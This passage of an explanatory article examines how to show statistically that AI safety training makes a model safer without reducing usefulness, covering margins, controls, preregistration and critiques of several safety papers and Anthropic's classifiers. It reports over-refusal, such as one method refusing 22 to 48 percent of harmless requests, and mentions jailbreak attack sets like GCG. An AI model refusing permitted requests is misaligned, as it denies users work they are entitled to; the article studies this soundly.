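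Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. Of 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of questions, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so about seven would be expected there by chance.

Changing the measure had a larger effect. Small models can solve few of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the benchmark's ratio was only 1.2 when the researchers counted correct answers. It rose to 7.0 when they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This measure might reveal damage to S before any answers change, but it can't replace accuracy in the joint claim, because users see only the model's answers. The study compared models trained on different data, so its ratios can help a developer choose benchmarks but can't prove that a particular test would detect damage from safety training.

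### Adding a model that is known to be worse

Some drug trials solve the problem by including a third group of patients, who take a placebo. If the existing drug beats the placebo, the result shows that the trial can detect a difference, a property called assay sensitivity. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design* (Scharpenberg and Brannath, 2023) calls passing the non-inferiority test "both easy and worthless" if the existing drug has no effect in the trial. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* points out that a trial without a placebo group can't demonstrate assay sensitivity from its own data.

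For a usefulness test, the developer can add a positive control, a model known to be worse than B, and require the test to detect the loss. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors in psoriatic arthritis*, the plan for a trial of reduced arthritis treatment, discusses adding a similar control, a group given a clearly inferior treatment. The researchers decided against it, partly because earlier trials had shown that their measures could detect differences. A developer can also cite earlier results, but only if the benchmark, prompts and scoring were the same.

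The control could be a smaller model, a heavily quantized version of B or an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoint has to come from well before the end of training, because neighbouring checkpoints can differ by a point or more through noise alone.

The control should also have the kind of damage that the developer wants to rule out. The FDA says that a study meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it. Quantization may make a model forget facts, while safety training may make it refuse. If the scoring software wrongly dropped refusals, the test could detect the quantized model's loss and still miss the loss in S. A better control for over-refusal is a copy of B with an instruction to refuse anything that sounds remotely dangerous.

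### How large the known loss should be

Heart-safety studies offer a precedent for choosing the size of the loss. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, and regulators worry about increases of around 5 milliseconds. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022) says that a study using a control drug already known to lengthen the interval must detect an increase above zero and be able to detect one of about 5 milliseconds. Detecting a much larger effect from the control might not show that the study could detect 5 milliseconds. The control's effect should also be about as large as usual, because an unusually small one suggests that the study underestimates changes.

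By the same reasoning, the known loss should be about one to two times the margin, or 2 to 4 points for S. Testing a model that loses 20 points would show only that the test can detect a very large loss. If 10% of questions are discordant, detecting a 2-point loss with 90% power takes about 2,600 questions, almost as many as ruling out a 2-point loss when there is none. The developer needs to establish the control's loss separately, for example with a larger test and answers checked by people.

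The developer should also run B a second time, as if it were another model. This negative control should show no difference. If it shows one, the server, prompt or scoring may have changed between runs. The rerun can't reveal the bug that sends every question to B, because the scores would still agree. That bug would show up when testing the worse model, which would score as well as B.

Suppose the developer repeats the usefulness test with 4,000 questions and adds both controls. The worse model is a quantized version of B with a known loss of 3 points.

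| Model compared with B | Change (points) | 95% interval | What the interval must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −0.8 | −1.78 to +0.18 | Lie above −2 |
| Quantized B | −3.0 | −4.09 to −1.91 | Lie below 0 |
| B again | +0.1 | −0.66 to +0.86 | Include 0 |

All three results meet their requirements. The extra requirements don't call for a correction for multiple tests, because S must still pass its own test. But they make it slightly harder to support a true claim, because an unchanged rerun will show a false difference about 5% of the time.

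A control with a loss this small would catch a broken test but could miss the faulty judge. With 15% random errors, the quantized model would typically show a loss of 2.1 points, with an interval of about −3.8 to −0.4. The test would still detect the loss, and the interval would include the true value of −3. A second control with a known loss of 10 points would reveal the problem more clearly. It would show a loss of about 7 points, and if a quarter of its answers truly differed from B's, the interval would run from about −8.9 to −5.1, which excludes the true value of −10.

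If the test can't detect the worse model, the developer can't conclude anything about S's usefulness from it. The European Medicines Agency warns that doubtful assay sensitivity may make a non-inferiority comparison uninterpretable. The developer has to repair the test and run it again, even if S passed easily.

Iyer and colleagues made a check of this kind in their study of AI-generated workflows. On the same 635 instructions and with the same 5-point margin, they compared two systems with GPT-5.2:

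| System | Difference from GPT-5.2 (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat with the new method | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1, best version | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | Not shown |

The interval for GPT-4.1 lies wholly below zero, so the test detected a loss rather than merely failing to show equivalence. The loss was about 1.7 times the margin, which is also a suitable size for this check. But it was measured in the same experiment by the same judge, so it can't show whether the judge's errors had shrunk the differences.

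In a sample of 100 workflows, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 91%. If the other 9% were all random judge errors, the measured differences would be 0.82 times the true ones. The corrected interval for GPT-5.3-chat would run from about −2.4 to +4.4, still within the margin. Iyer and colleagues ran each system only once, so they had no repeat runs to show how much the results would vary by chance.

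## Fixing the plan before seeing the results

Testing S has required many decisions, and most of them have more than one defensible answer. A developer who makes them after seeing the results can choose the answers under which S passes, perhaps without noticing. At least seven of these decisions can change the verdict:

- which checkpoint of S to report
- which benchmarks to include
- which judge scores the answers
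- how to word and format the prompts
- how large the margin is
- which answers to exclude
- when to stop collecting answers

Exclusions alone can reverse a result. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold from patients medical information that they give to doctors, and scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the harm of what it left out. GPT-5.2 appeared to do worse for doctors, by 0.52 points. But 17 of its answers to doctors and one to patients were empty, and each had received a 4. Without the empty answers, GPT-5.2 did worse for patients, by 0.41 points.

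The choice of judge can matter as much. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of a large Llama model to stop it from taking harmful actions with software tools. The measured rate of harmful actions fell by 38.6 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses and by 12.4 points when Grok 4.5 did.

### How a few choices add up

Suppose S is much safer than B but truly loses exactly 2 points of accuracy, so the joint claim is false. With a fixed plan, S passes 2.5% of the time. The table shows what happens if the developer tries some alternatives and reports one that passes. Each row adds a choice to those above it.

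| What the developer chooses after seeing results | Chance of a false joint claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| The best of three checkpoints | 6% |
| The better of two prompt formats | 10% |
| The better of two benchmarks | 20% |
| A margin of 2.5 points if nothing passes with 2 | 56% |

The calculation assumes that each benchmark has 2,000 questions, that 10% of them are discordant, and that S loses 2 points under every combination. It also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same benchmark and none between benchmarks. In the last row, "false" still means false by the 2-point margin the users accepted.

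The first three choices give 12 combinations, but a developer who stops at the first one that passes may run only two or three and never think of them as separate tests.

Choosing the best checkpoint also makes the loss look smaller. In this example, the best of the three would show an average loss of about 1.6 points instead of 2. The solution is to choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and test it on another. Bonás and colleagues did something similar. They used 86 tasks to check the effect on ordinary tool use when deciding how strongly to alter each model, then measured that effect on 914 others. But they had already seen earlier results on their final safety scenarios, so they say the new results there are not an independent replication.

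A developer who can choose when to stop testing also gets several chances to pass. Suppose the developer checks the interval after every 2,000 questions and stops as soon as S passes. If S truly loses 2 points, the chance of a false claim is 4.2% with two checks, 7.1% with five and 9.7% with ten. The developer can avoid this by analyzing the results only once, or by planning the checks in advance and making each one stricter. The European Medicines Agency warns that recalculating a drug trial's sample size partway through can substantially raise the type I error rate of a non-inferiority comparison, even if the people recalculating it don't know which patients received which treatment.

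### What the plan has to contain

The plan should be detailed enough that two people who followed it separately would reach the same verdict. The developer's test with 2,000 questions was inconclusive, so suppose it plans a new and larger one. A short plan could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | S complies with fewer harmful requests than B and answers everyday questions about as accurately |
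| Models | B and the final checkpoint of S, with the same system prompt, temperature and limit on answer length |
| Safety endpoint | Share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that the model complies with, according to one named version of a judge |
| Usefulness endpoint | Share of 7,800 new questions that the model answers correctly; refusals and unusable answers count as wrong |
| Margin | 2 points, from the survey of users |
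| Decision rule | Make the claim only if the paired 95% interval for compliance lies below 0 and the one for accuracy lies above −2 |
| Checks on the test | The quantized model must show a loss, and a second run of B must show no difference; otherwise repair the test and start again with new questions |
| Check on the judge | People who don't know which model wrote each answer review 200 verdicts per model |
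| Exclusions | None; repeat a request once if the server drops it before the model receives it |
| Stopping | One analysis, after all the answers are in |
| Wording if only safety passes | "S is safer than B, but we have not shown that it is as accurate" |
| Earlier results | S failed a test with 2,000 questions (interval −2.19 to +0.59); none of them appear in this test |
| Any other analysis | Exploratory |

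These numbers of prompts and questions give the two main tests 90% joint power if S really loses 0.8 points of accuracy.

The entry on earlier results matters because the developer would have made the claim if the first test had passed. If S truly loses 2 points, it has a 4.9% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests. Readers who know about the first test can take this into account.

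*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' statements about themselves, is a useful example for the wording field. Before scoring the final test, its researchers wrote replacement text for each claim that might fail, which is easier to do honestly before seeing a disappointing result.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, published a much longer protocol in October. They plan to test how the language of a question, and of a model's written reasoning, affects accuracy and cost. Their rule for calling a language choice more efficient has the same form as the joint claim, with lower cost in place of greater safety:

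- the interval for the change in accuracy must lie above −2 points
- for at least one cost, such as time or energy, the interval for the ratio of new to old must lie below 1
- every other main cost must stay within its own limit

If only some of these conditions hold, Zhu and Wang will report the individual results but not claim greater efficiency overall. They will also not make the overall claim if the energy readings fail their quality checks, however good the other results are. This prevents them from leaving out an unfavorable measurement and still claiming greater efficiency.

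The protocol also bars the researchers from using a pilot to choose the languages, models, hypotheses or reporting thresholds. They may use it to set the limits on reasoning length and to estimate how many questions they need. Once the main study begins, they can't stop it early or extend it because of the results so far.

Several important numbers in the protocol are still undecided, including the margin, which Zhu and Wang call an initial planning value. They started from 240 questions, but a rough simulation suggested that 2,352 were needed. A study with 240 questions and a 2-point margin would probably be inconclusive even if accuracy hadn't changed. The protocol has no results yet, and it will bind the researchers only after they freeze these numbers.

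### Who can check the plan

An internal plan helps a developer avoid fooling itself, but readers have to take the developer's word that it wrote the plan before seeing the results and then followed it.

In public registration, an independent website such as the Open Science Framework stores a dated copy of the plan. Gringras registered eight hypotheses there before the main data collection, so anyone can compare the paper with the plan. The date shows when the researchers registered the plan, but not whether they had already seen results. Singh, who calls preregistration "a claim about ordering", lists what happened out of order in the audit of compressed models. Singh had already run two trial comparisons and knew their results, and had collected quotes for five of the claims the audit might cover.

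A company that doesn't want to publish its harmful prompts or unreleased test questions can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and reveal the plan later. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which tests prompts for a language model specialized in longevity, used fingerprints for its analysis scripts, and the analysis stops if a script no longer matches its fingerprint. A developer could still publish ten fingerprints and later reveal only the most convenient plan. A public registry that lists every plan the developer has deposited would prevent this.

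A date or a fingerprint doesn't show that the plan is any good, since a developer could register a margin as loose as 10 points and follow the plan perfectly. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the question and the methods before the data exist. If they approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow it. Reviewers can therefore object to a margin while there is still time to change it, and a failed test is less likely to go unpublished. But the review can take months. A company with a release date could ask an outside evaluator to review its plan instead, then publish the evaluator's comments.

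### Changing the claim after a test fails

Suppose the developer expected S to be more accurate than B and planned only a superiority test. The interval for the change in accuracy runs from −1.1 to +1.4 points, so the test fails. The developer then announces that S is "no less useful" because the interval lies above −1.5. But S could not have failed this second test, because the developer could always choose a wide enough margin after seeing the result.

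The European Medicines Agency says that switching a trial from superiority to non-inferiority after it has started is rarely acceptable. Such a trial has no preset non-inferiority margin, and its comparator and estimand may be wrong for the new question. Patients not taking their medicine is also often a bigger problem for non-inferiority, and the researchers may not have planned for it. Similarly, a model developer who planned only to show an improvement had little reason to check that the test could detect a loss.

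The joint claim allows another kind of switch. If S fails the test for "safer and no less useful", the developer could test for "more useful and no less safe" instead. If S is really identical to B, both claims are false, and being able to make either one raises the chance of a false claim from 2.5% to almost 5%.

Testing non-inferiority first and superiority second doesn't have this problem. S can reach the second test only by passing the first, as when the developer tests safety before usefulness, so the chance of a false claim stays at or below 2.5%. Testing a single endpoint this way doesn't need a plan, but the European Medicines Agency requires one because researchers may also use the trial to make claims about other endpoints.

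Researchers sometimes add a margin late for good reasons, and Bonás and colleagues show how to report it. They compared two methods for finding the change to make inside a model, and their planned tests found no clear difference. A reviewer suggested testing whether the methods were equivalent within 7 points. All five comparisons passed, but Bonás and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had already seen the main results. They add that nobody had established that a 7-point difference is negligible.

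That caution is justified, because the result depends on the margin. One of the five comparisons in the main analysis had an interval from −7.01 to +3.15 points. The equivalence test used narrower intervals, which would put the lower end at roughly −6, so this comparison would probably have failed with a margin of 5 points.

One of Gringras's registered hypotheses was that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between what they tell doctors and what they tell patients. The correlation was only 0.10. With only five models, it would have had to be above 0.90 to reach significance, so this result did not show that safety training makes no difference. Gringras also tested whether the correlation was close enough to zero to ignore, within 0.30 on either side. That test failed too, with an interval from −0.79 to +0.85. Gringras concludes that the data show neither the expected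 relationship nor its absence.

### Public benchmarks, new models and exploratory research

One objection to registration is that developers have already seen the popular benchmarks. A developer may know which benchmark scores usually hold up after safety training and register only those benchmarks. The developer can disclose what it knows, as Singh did, but results on new questions are better evidence.

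*Strangers to Themselves* held out part of its data for a final test. The researchers used the rest to settle their methods and predictions, then scored the held-out data once. Nine of 13 predictions came out exactly as specified. The other four did not, which shows that results can change on new data even when the same team uses the same methods.

Zhu and Wang go further and will generate their questions only after they freeze the plan, so nobody can choose a plan to suit them. A computer program will write the questions, starting from a random number that a public service will publish on a later date. This works well for puzzles with computable answers, but less well for medical advice or essays.

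A third party can also keep the test questions hidden from the developer. In July, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data that their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program starts with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST plans to add language tasks later, so a chatbot's developer can't yet use the program to show that safety training left the chatbot just as useful. NIST also cautions that early results may not predict performance in other uses. Even with a hidden test set, a developer could choose its margin or checkpoint after seeing the scores, so it still needs a plan that fixes both beforehand.

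A plan can specify a rule for choosing the model, so that it doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses such a rule to take advantage of frequent releases. The researchers first tried their methods on 14 existing models. On 25 March they registered the data, settings, exclusions and thresholds, and committed to testing the next eligible model to be released, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. They then tested five later models as exploratory follow-ups. They could not have seen any of these results when they registered the plan, because the models did not exist yet. A developer that releases a model every few months could reuse one plan in the same way, changing only the questions.

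Registration also works for research that consists mostly of trying things out, because only the final test that supports the claim needs a registered plan. A developer might train 50 versions of S before finding one worth testing, and nobody could plan all of that work. If the developer picks the best of the 50 on one set of questions and tests it once on new ones, the type I error rate is still 2.5%.

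The paper can then say which results were planned. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models handle intermediate values, labels each analysis as, for example, "pre-registered", "exploratory" or "pilot". One registered test required a gain of 8.25 points. The measured gain was 6.4, and the paper calls the result unclear.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from their plans. They should report each change and, where possible, the result that the original plan would have given. Gringras does this in a table that sets the registered analysis beside the one used. The changes are substantial. The plan excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot. Gringras also did not carry out a planned check of the main scoring method against doctors' ratings. The main results are therefore closer to exploratory findings than the word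 "pre-registered" in the paper's title suggests.

The table also shows that one conclusion depends on the changes. The first hypothesis was that every model leaves out important medical information. In the analysis Gringras used, all six models met the registered threshold. Under the original plan, which excluded empty answers and averaged the scores for each scenario, only five did.

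## How research papers support the claim

Three recent surveys of AI benchmarks give some idea of how researchers measure safety and capability, but none examined the claim that a model is both safer and no less useful.

Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. This suggests that such tests are uncommon in AI research, but the review covers papers that introduce benchmarks rather than safety methods. It also can't show how many of the conclusions were sound, since researchers can run a statistical test and still treat "no significant difference" as proof of no loss.

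*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Pass/fail results work well in paired comparisons, but only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm. On the others, a model could get the same score after it stopped telling rude jokes and started explaining how to build weapons.

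The third survey deals with AI agents, which use tools and take actions. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 benchmarks by how they treat usefulness:

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 24 |
| Safety and usefulness, reported separately | 12 |
| Safety and usefulness in one combined score | 3 |
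| Over-refusal | 1 |

A few benchmarks fell near the boundary between categories, so the counts are approximate. The 12 with separate results for safety and usefulness suit the joint claim best, because they test both on the same kind of work. A paper can add a capability test to a safety-only benchmark, so the other counts don't show that researchers ignore usefulness.

Li and colleagues also compared how four benchmarks ranked twelve models. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the agreement was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks test different risks, but a paper that calls a model "safer" based on one of them may be describing only one kind of safety.

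Safety tests are also often small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common sets of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's safety training, contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If a model complies with 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues say safety papers rarely report this uncertainty, though they didn't count how many do.

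### Four papers that make the claim

The following four papers illustrate how researchers support the joint claim. They are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common any practice is.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning models for recognising harmful requests and removes the part of any safety update that would harm their reasoning. The paper reports better safety "without compromising general reasoning capabilities".

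*SAFETY INSTINCTS* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents SIRL, a method that rewards a model for giving answers it is confident in. This makes the model safer because models tend to be more confident when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. SIRL raised the share of jailbreak attempts that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted from 82.8% to 99.9%, "while preserving performance on mathematics, coding, and conversation benchmarks".

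In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) use a small detector to monitor the internal state of models that process both images and text. The detector switches on a safety module when the next words look risky. On their main model, the average safety score rose from 86.56 to 88.88 and the average general score fell from 67.85 to 67.64. They describe this as "preserving general multimodal capability".

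*Alignment Pretraining* studies models trained from scratch on data that included synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the data. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. On the main set, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The paper describes the effect on general capabilities as "marginal".

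| Question | Sun and colleagues (SAVeR²) | Shen and colleagues (SIRL) | Ma and colleagues (SafeRI) | *Alignment Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which baseline? | Same model before safety training | Same model before safety training | Same model without the safety module | Model trained without the added documents |
| What margin? | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| What interval for usefulness? | None | None | None, but spread across three training runs for two of four models | None |
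| Were both parts required? | No; harmonic mean of safety and capability | No stated rule | No stated rule; two averages on a plot | No stated rule |
| How many general benchmarks? | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Plan fixed in advance? | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The baselines are mostly good. The lack of margins for acceptable loss is a bigger problem, because without them words like "preserving" and "marginal" can describe a loss of almost any size.

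### What margin the data could support

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. Any loss therefore counts as a tax, which is equivalent to setting a margin of zero. On their own benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model had a safety tax, as its average general score fell from 65.50 to 64.82. The averages of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models rose by 1.45 and 0.49 points.

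The paper also proves an upper limit on how much reasoning performance the model loses. That limit is above zero and depends on how sharply reasoning performance changes during training, which the paper does not quantify. The proof explains why the method should reduce the loss, but only a test can show how large the loss is.

The 0.68-point drop could easily be due to chance. One of the five benchmarks, a mathematics competition called AIME, has only 30 problems. One more correct answer there would raise the overall average by 0.67 points, almost canceling the drop.

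The published benchmark sizes allow an estimate of which losses the data rule out. Without per-question results, the best available method is Wang's rule of thumb for paired standard errors. The next table applies it to the 7-billion-parameter model, assuming the researchers used all of MMLU.

| Benchmark | Questions | Change (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.0 | −17.7 to +17.7 |
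| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | +0.3 | −2.0 to +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 166 | −6.0 | −13.5 to +1.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | +0.6 | −4.1 to +5.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | +1.8 | +1.0 to +2.6 |
| **Average** | | **−0.7** | **−4.7 to +3.3** |

The average would pass a non-inferiority test only with a margin of more than about 4.7 points. AIME accounts for almost four fifths of the uncertainty in the average, measured by variance, because it has the same weight as MMLU despite having few problems. The largest measured loss is on LiveCodeBench, where the model solved 56 problems instead of 66. That loss might be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a loss of 13 points.

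The same method can also produce a clear result. Sun and colleagues trained a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. With 14,042 questions, the interval for the change runs from about −1.9 to −0.8 points. This counts as a tax under their definition, but a developer with a 2-point margin could call the model non-inferior on general knowledge.

SIRL has similar problems with small benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.8 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on MATH-500, but the approximate intervals are −6.2 to +7.8 and −2.7 to +4.7, so neither result rules out a 2-point loss.

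Shen and colleagues tested four models on six general benchmarks, and 19 of the 24 scores rose, two stayed the same and three fell. Together, these results are better evidence against a broad loss than any single comparison, although they aren't independent because the models answered the same questions. Two of the three declines were on AlpacaEval, the only conversation benchmark, where the two Qwen models lost 2.3 and 1.5 points. The evidence is therefore weakest for conversation, one of the three abilities the claim names.

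### Refusing harmless requests

SAVeR² had a much larger effect on over-refusal than on the general benchmarks. Sun and colleagues measured it on three sets of harmless requests and averaged the results:

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Harmless requests refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.67% | 51.68 |
| SAVeR² without training against over-refusal | 47.67% | 98.99 |
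| SAVeR² with training against over-refusal | 22.33% | 96.05 |

The SAVeR² paper reports "significantly lower over-refusal rates", which is true in comparison with several other safety methods. RealSafe-R1, for example, refused 64.67% of the harmless requests. But even the better version of SAVeR² refused almost five times as many harmless requests as the original model, an increase of 17.7 percentage points. To claim that a model is both safer and no less useful, over-refusal must also be compared with the original model's rate, and no plausible margin would allow an increase that large.

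The safety scores in the main results match those of the version that refused 47.67% of these harmless requests. That version may score close to the original in mathematics and programming, but its refusals make it less useful. The version with fewer refusals has no matching set of general scores, so the best refusal and capability figures come from different models.

SIRL rewards confident answers, many of which are refusals, so over-refusal is an obvious risk. Shen and colleagues include no benchmark for it, although they observed that models trained for longer sometimes refused harmless questions, and they warn that pushing the method too far can cause over-refusal. Mathematics and programming tests are unlikely to reveal this problem.

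SafeRI's safety average includes XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 that are actually harmful. A model can lose points by refusing the harmless prompts or complying with the harmful ones. With SafeRI, a Llama model's XSTest score fell by 4.1 points while its safety average rose by 0.8. The combined XSTest score doesn't show how much of the decline came from refusing harmless prompts, so a paper claiming that a model is both safer and no less useful should report separate scores for the two kinds of prompts.

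### Losses behind an average

The general average can hide losses as well. On the smallest model that Ma and colleagues tested, with 2 billion parameters, it rose by 1.16 points:

| Benchmark | Original model | With SafeRI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 64.36 | 73.37 | +9.01 |
| MM-Vet | 70.76 | 66.14 | −4.62 |
| BLINK | 48.03 | 47.13 | −0.90 |
| **Average** | **61.05** | **62.21** | **+1.16** |

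The increase comes entirely from a nine-point gain on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding. A gain that large is surprising because the safety module should stay off during ordinary questions. It may reflect a change in how the model formats its answers rather than in what it understands. In the average, this gain hides a 4.6-point loss on MM-Vet, which tests open-ended answers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the averages conceal variation between benchmarks.

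In *Alignment Pretraining*, the average over seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points, depending on when the researchers added the documents. The model trained on them throughout lost 11 points each on ARC Easy (school science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The two models trained on them only near the end had smaller average drops but lost 6 points on MMLU.

Losses of this size would fail the 2-point margin in the running example. The researchers list all of them and argue that they are too small to justify rejecting the method, given the improvement in alignment. This supports using the method but doesn't show that it leaves models equally capable. The general scores come from models that had gone through ordinary safety and instruction training, so the improvement in alignment should be measured at the same stage. At that stage, with a prompt asking the model to be helpful,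 honest and harmless, misaligned choices fell from 34% to 9%, rather than from 45% to 9%. The results support a claim that the models became much better aligned on this test and somewhat less capable.

### Settings chosen on the same benchmarks

The developers of a safety method have to choose its settings somehow, but the benchmarks they use for this no longer provide a fair final test. Ma and colleagues tried three values for how long the safety module stays on after the detector finds a risk, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

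| Tokens | Safety average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| 4 | 88.84 | 65.00 |
| 8 | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| 12 | 86.54 | 67.07 |

The researchers chose 8 tokens because that gave the best results on both averages, then reported those averages as the main result. With 4 tokens, the loss of general capability would have been 2.85 points instead of 0.21. They chose the detector's threshold similarly, using five of the benchmarks they also reported.

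SafeRI is the only one of the four methods with published results from repeated training runs. For the main model, the general average over three runs was 67.64, with a standard deviation of 0.59. Treating the original model's score as exact gives a 95% interval of about −1.7 to +1.3 points for the change in that average, and +2.0 to +2.6 for the safety gain. On these figures alone, the main model would pass both parts of the joint claim with a 2-point margin. But the intervals cover only the randomness of training, not the choice of questions or the advantage gained by picking the best settings.

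Shen and colleagues list 50 training steps in their settings but report results after 30, which they say gave the best balance between safety and capability. They also tried several strengths for the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The weakest penalty gave a Llama model its highest safety score but lowered its scores by 5.6 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 3.7 points on HumanEval. This method therefore does have a trade-off between safety and capability, and the claim of no loss depends on having found settings that avoid it.

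### Examples of better practice

SafeRI's results support the narrower claim that switching its safety module on only when needed preserves more capability than leaving it on all the time. Ma and colleagues compared the two versions, and the general average was higher with selective use on all four models, by between 4.1 and 17.4 points. This is good evidence for the claim because both versions share the same safety module. It doesn't show that SafeRI preserves all of the original capability.

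*Alignment Pretraining* checks its safety result particularly well. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 scenario questions but deliberately wrote none for another 1,503, which came from different sources. Misaligned choices on the second set fell from 40% to 6%, so the models had learned more than how to answer the scenarios in the documents.

Afrasyab's study of medical prompts comes closer to the standard for both parts of the claim because it checks the safety judge and reports the lost accuracy as a drawback. Bonás and colleagues also set a useful example by choosing their settings on one set of tasks and measuring side effects on another. A safety paper could combine these practices with a margin based on what users would accept.

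### When current practice is good enough

Researchers can reasonably defend using less evidence than a drug trial would, most obviously because training models and testing their safety can take so much computation. Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time, too much for its researchers to repeat runs and see how much the results varied. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, a widely used method for finding jailbreaks, runs the model 256,000 times for each harmful prompt at its default settings.

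Cost is a good reason to use few training runs or few prompts in this kind of attack. It is a weaker reason to keep a usefulness test small, because that test usually needs only one answer per question. Beyer and colleagues make the same point about over-refusal tests. Once researchers have saved the answers, calculating a paired interval takes almost no computation.

A second defence is that large effects don't need elaborate statistics, which is often true for safety claims. Shen and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests with 20 kinds of attack, so their 2,000 trials per model are not independent. Even if these counted as only 100 independent observations, the interval for the larger Qwen model's 17.1-point improvement would start at about 10 points. Large losses, such as the over-refusal caused by SAVeR², are just as obvious.

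This defence can't support the claim that a model is no less useful, because that is a claim of a small effect. It also doesn't help when the safety gain is small. SafeRI raised the average safety scores of the other three models by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, and Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs for two of them.

The third defence is that researchers may want to share a promising method before the models they tested are out of date, and that others can test it more thoroughly later. Beyer and colleagues accept that small, noisy experiments can offer useful insights or show that an idea works. However, they point out that when papers use different subsets of prompts, later researchers have to rerun the older methods to compare them fairly. Small details of the setup also affect results. In their own tests of one attack on one Llama model, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across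 setups that a careful researcher might reasonably use.

Speed is a good reason to publish an early result, but not to word it as if the thorough test had been done. An accurate early report on the 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model could read, "The average general score fell by 0.7 points, and we can't rule out a loss of nearly 5 points."

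## How AI companies support the claim

AI companies can test a safety measure on far more data than most academics can, including their own users' conversations. Even so, one of the best-known company claims that a safety measure reduces usefulness only slightly is based on a sample of 5,000 conversations and an ordinary test that found no statistically significant difference.

### Nineteen more refusals

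In early 2025, Anthropic described two filters for its Claude models. One reads the user's prompt, the other reads Claude's answer, and either can block the exchange. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects that in this case covered chemical weapons. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), called this a slight increase that was "not statistically significant".

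The baseline is a good one, because it is the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model without the filters. But the paper shows the two refusal rates only in a chart, with a separate error bar for each. An increase of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is 19 more refusals, and the interval around it depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Refusal rate without filters | 95% interval for the increase (points) |
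|---|---|---|
| As if from separate samples | 1% | −0.05 to +0.81 |
| As if from separate samples | 2% | −0.19 to +0.95 |
| As if from separate samples | 4% | −0.41 to +1.17 |
| Same answers with and without filters | Any | +0.23 to +0.59 |

The first three intervals include zero, which matches the announcement. But a filter can't make Claude answer a question that it would otherwise refuse. If the filters judged the same answers that the unguarded model gave, they added 19 refusals and removed none, so the refusal rate certainly rose. The last row shows by how much, using an exact method because added refusals are rare.

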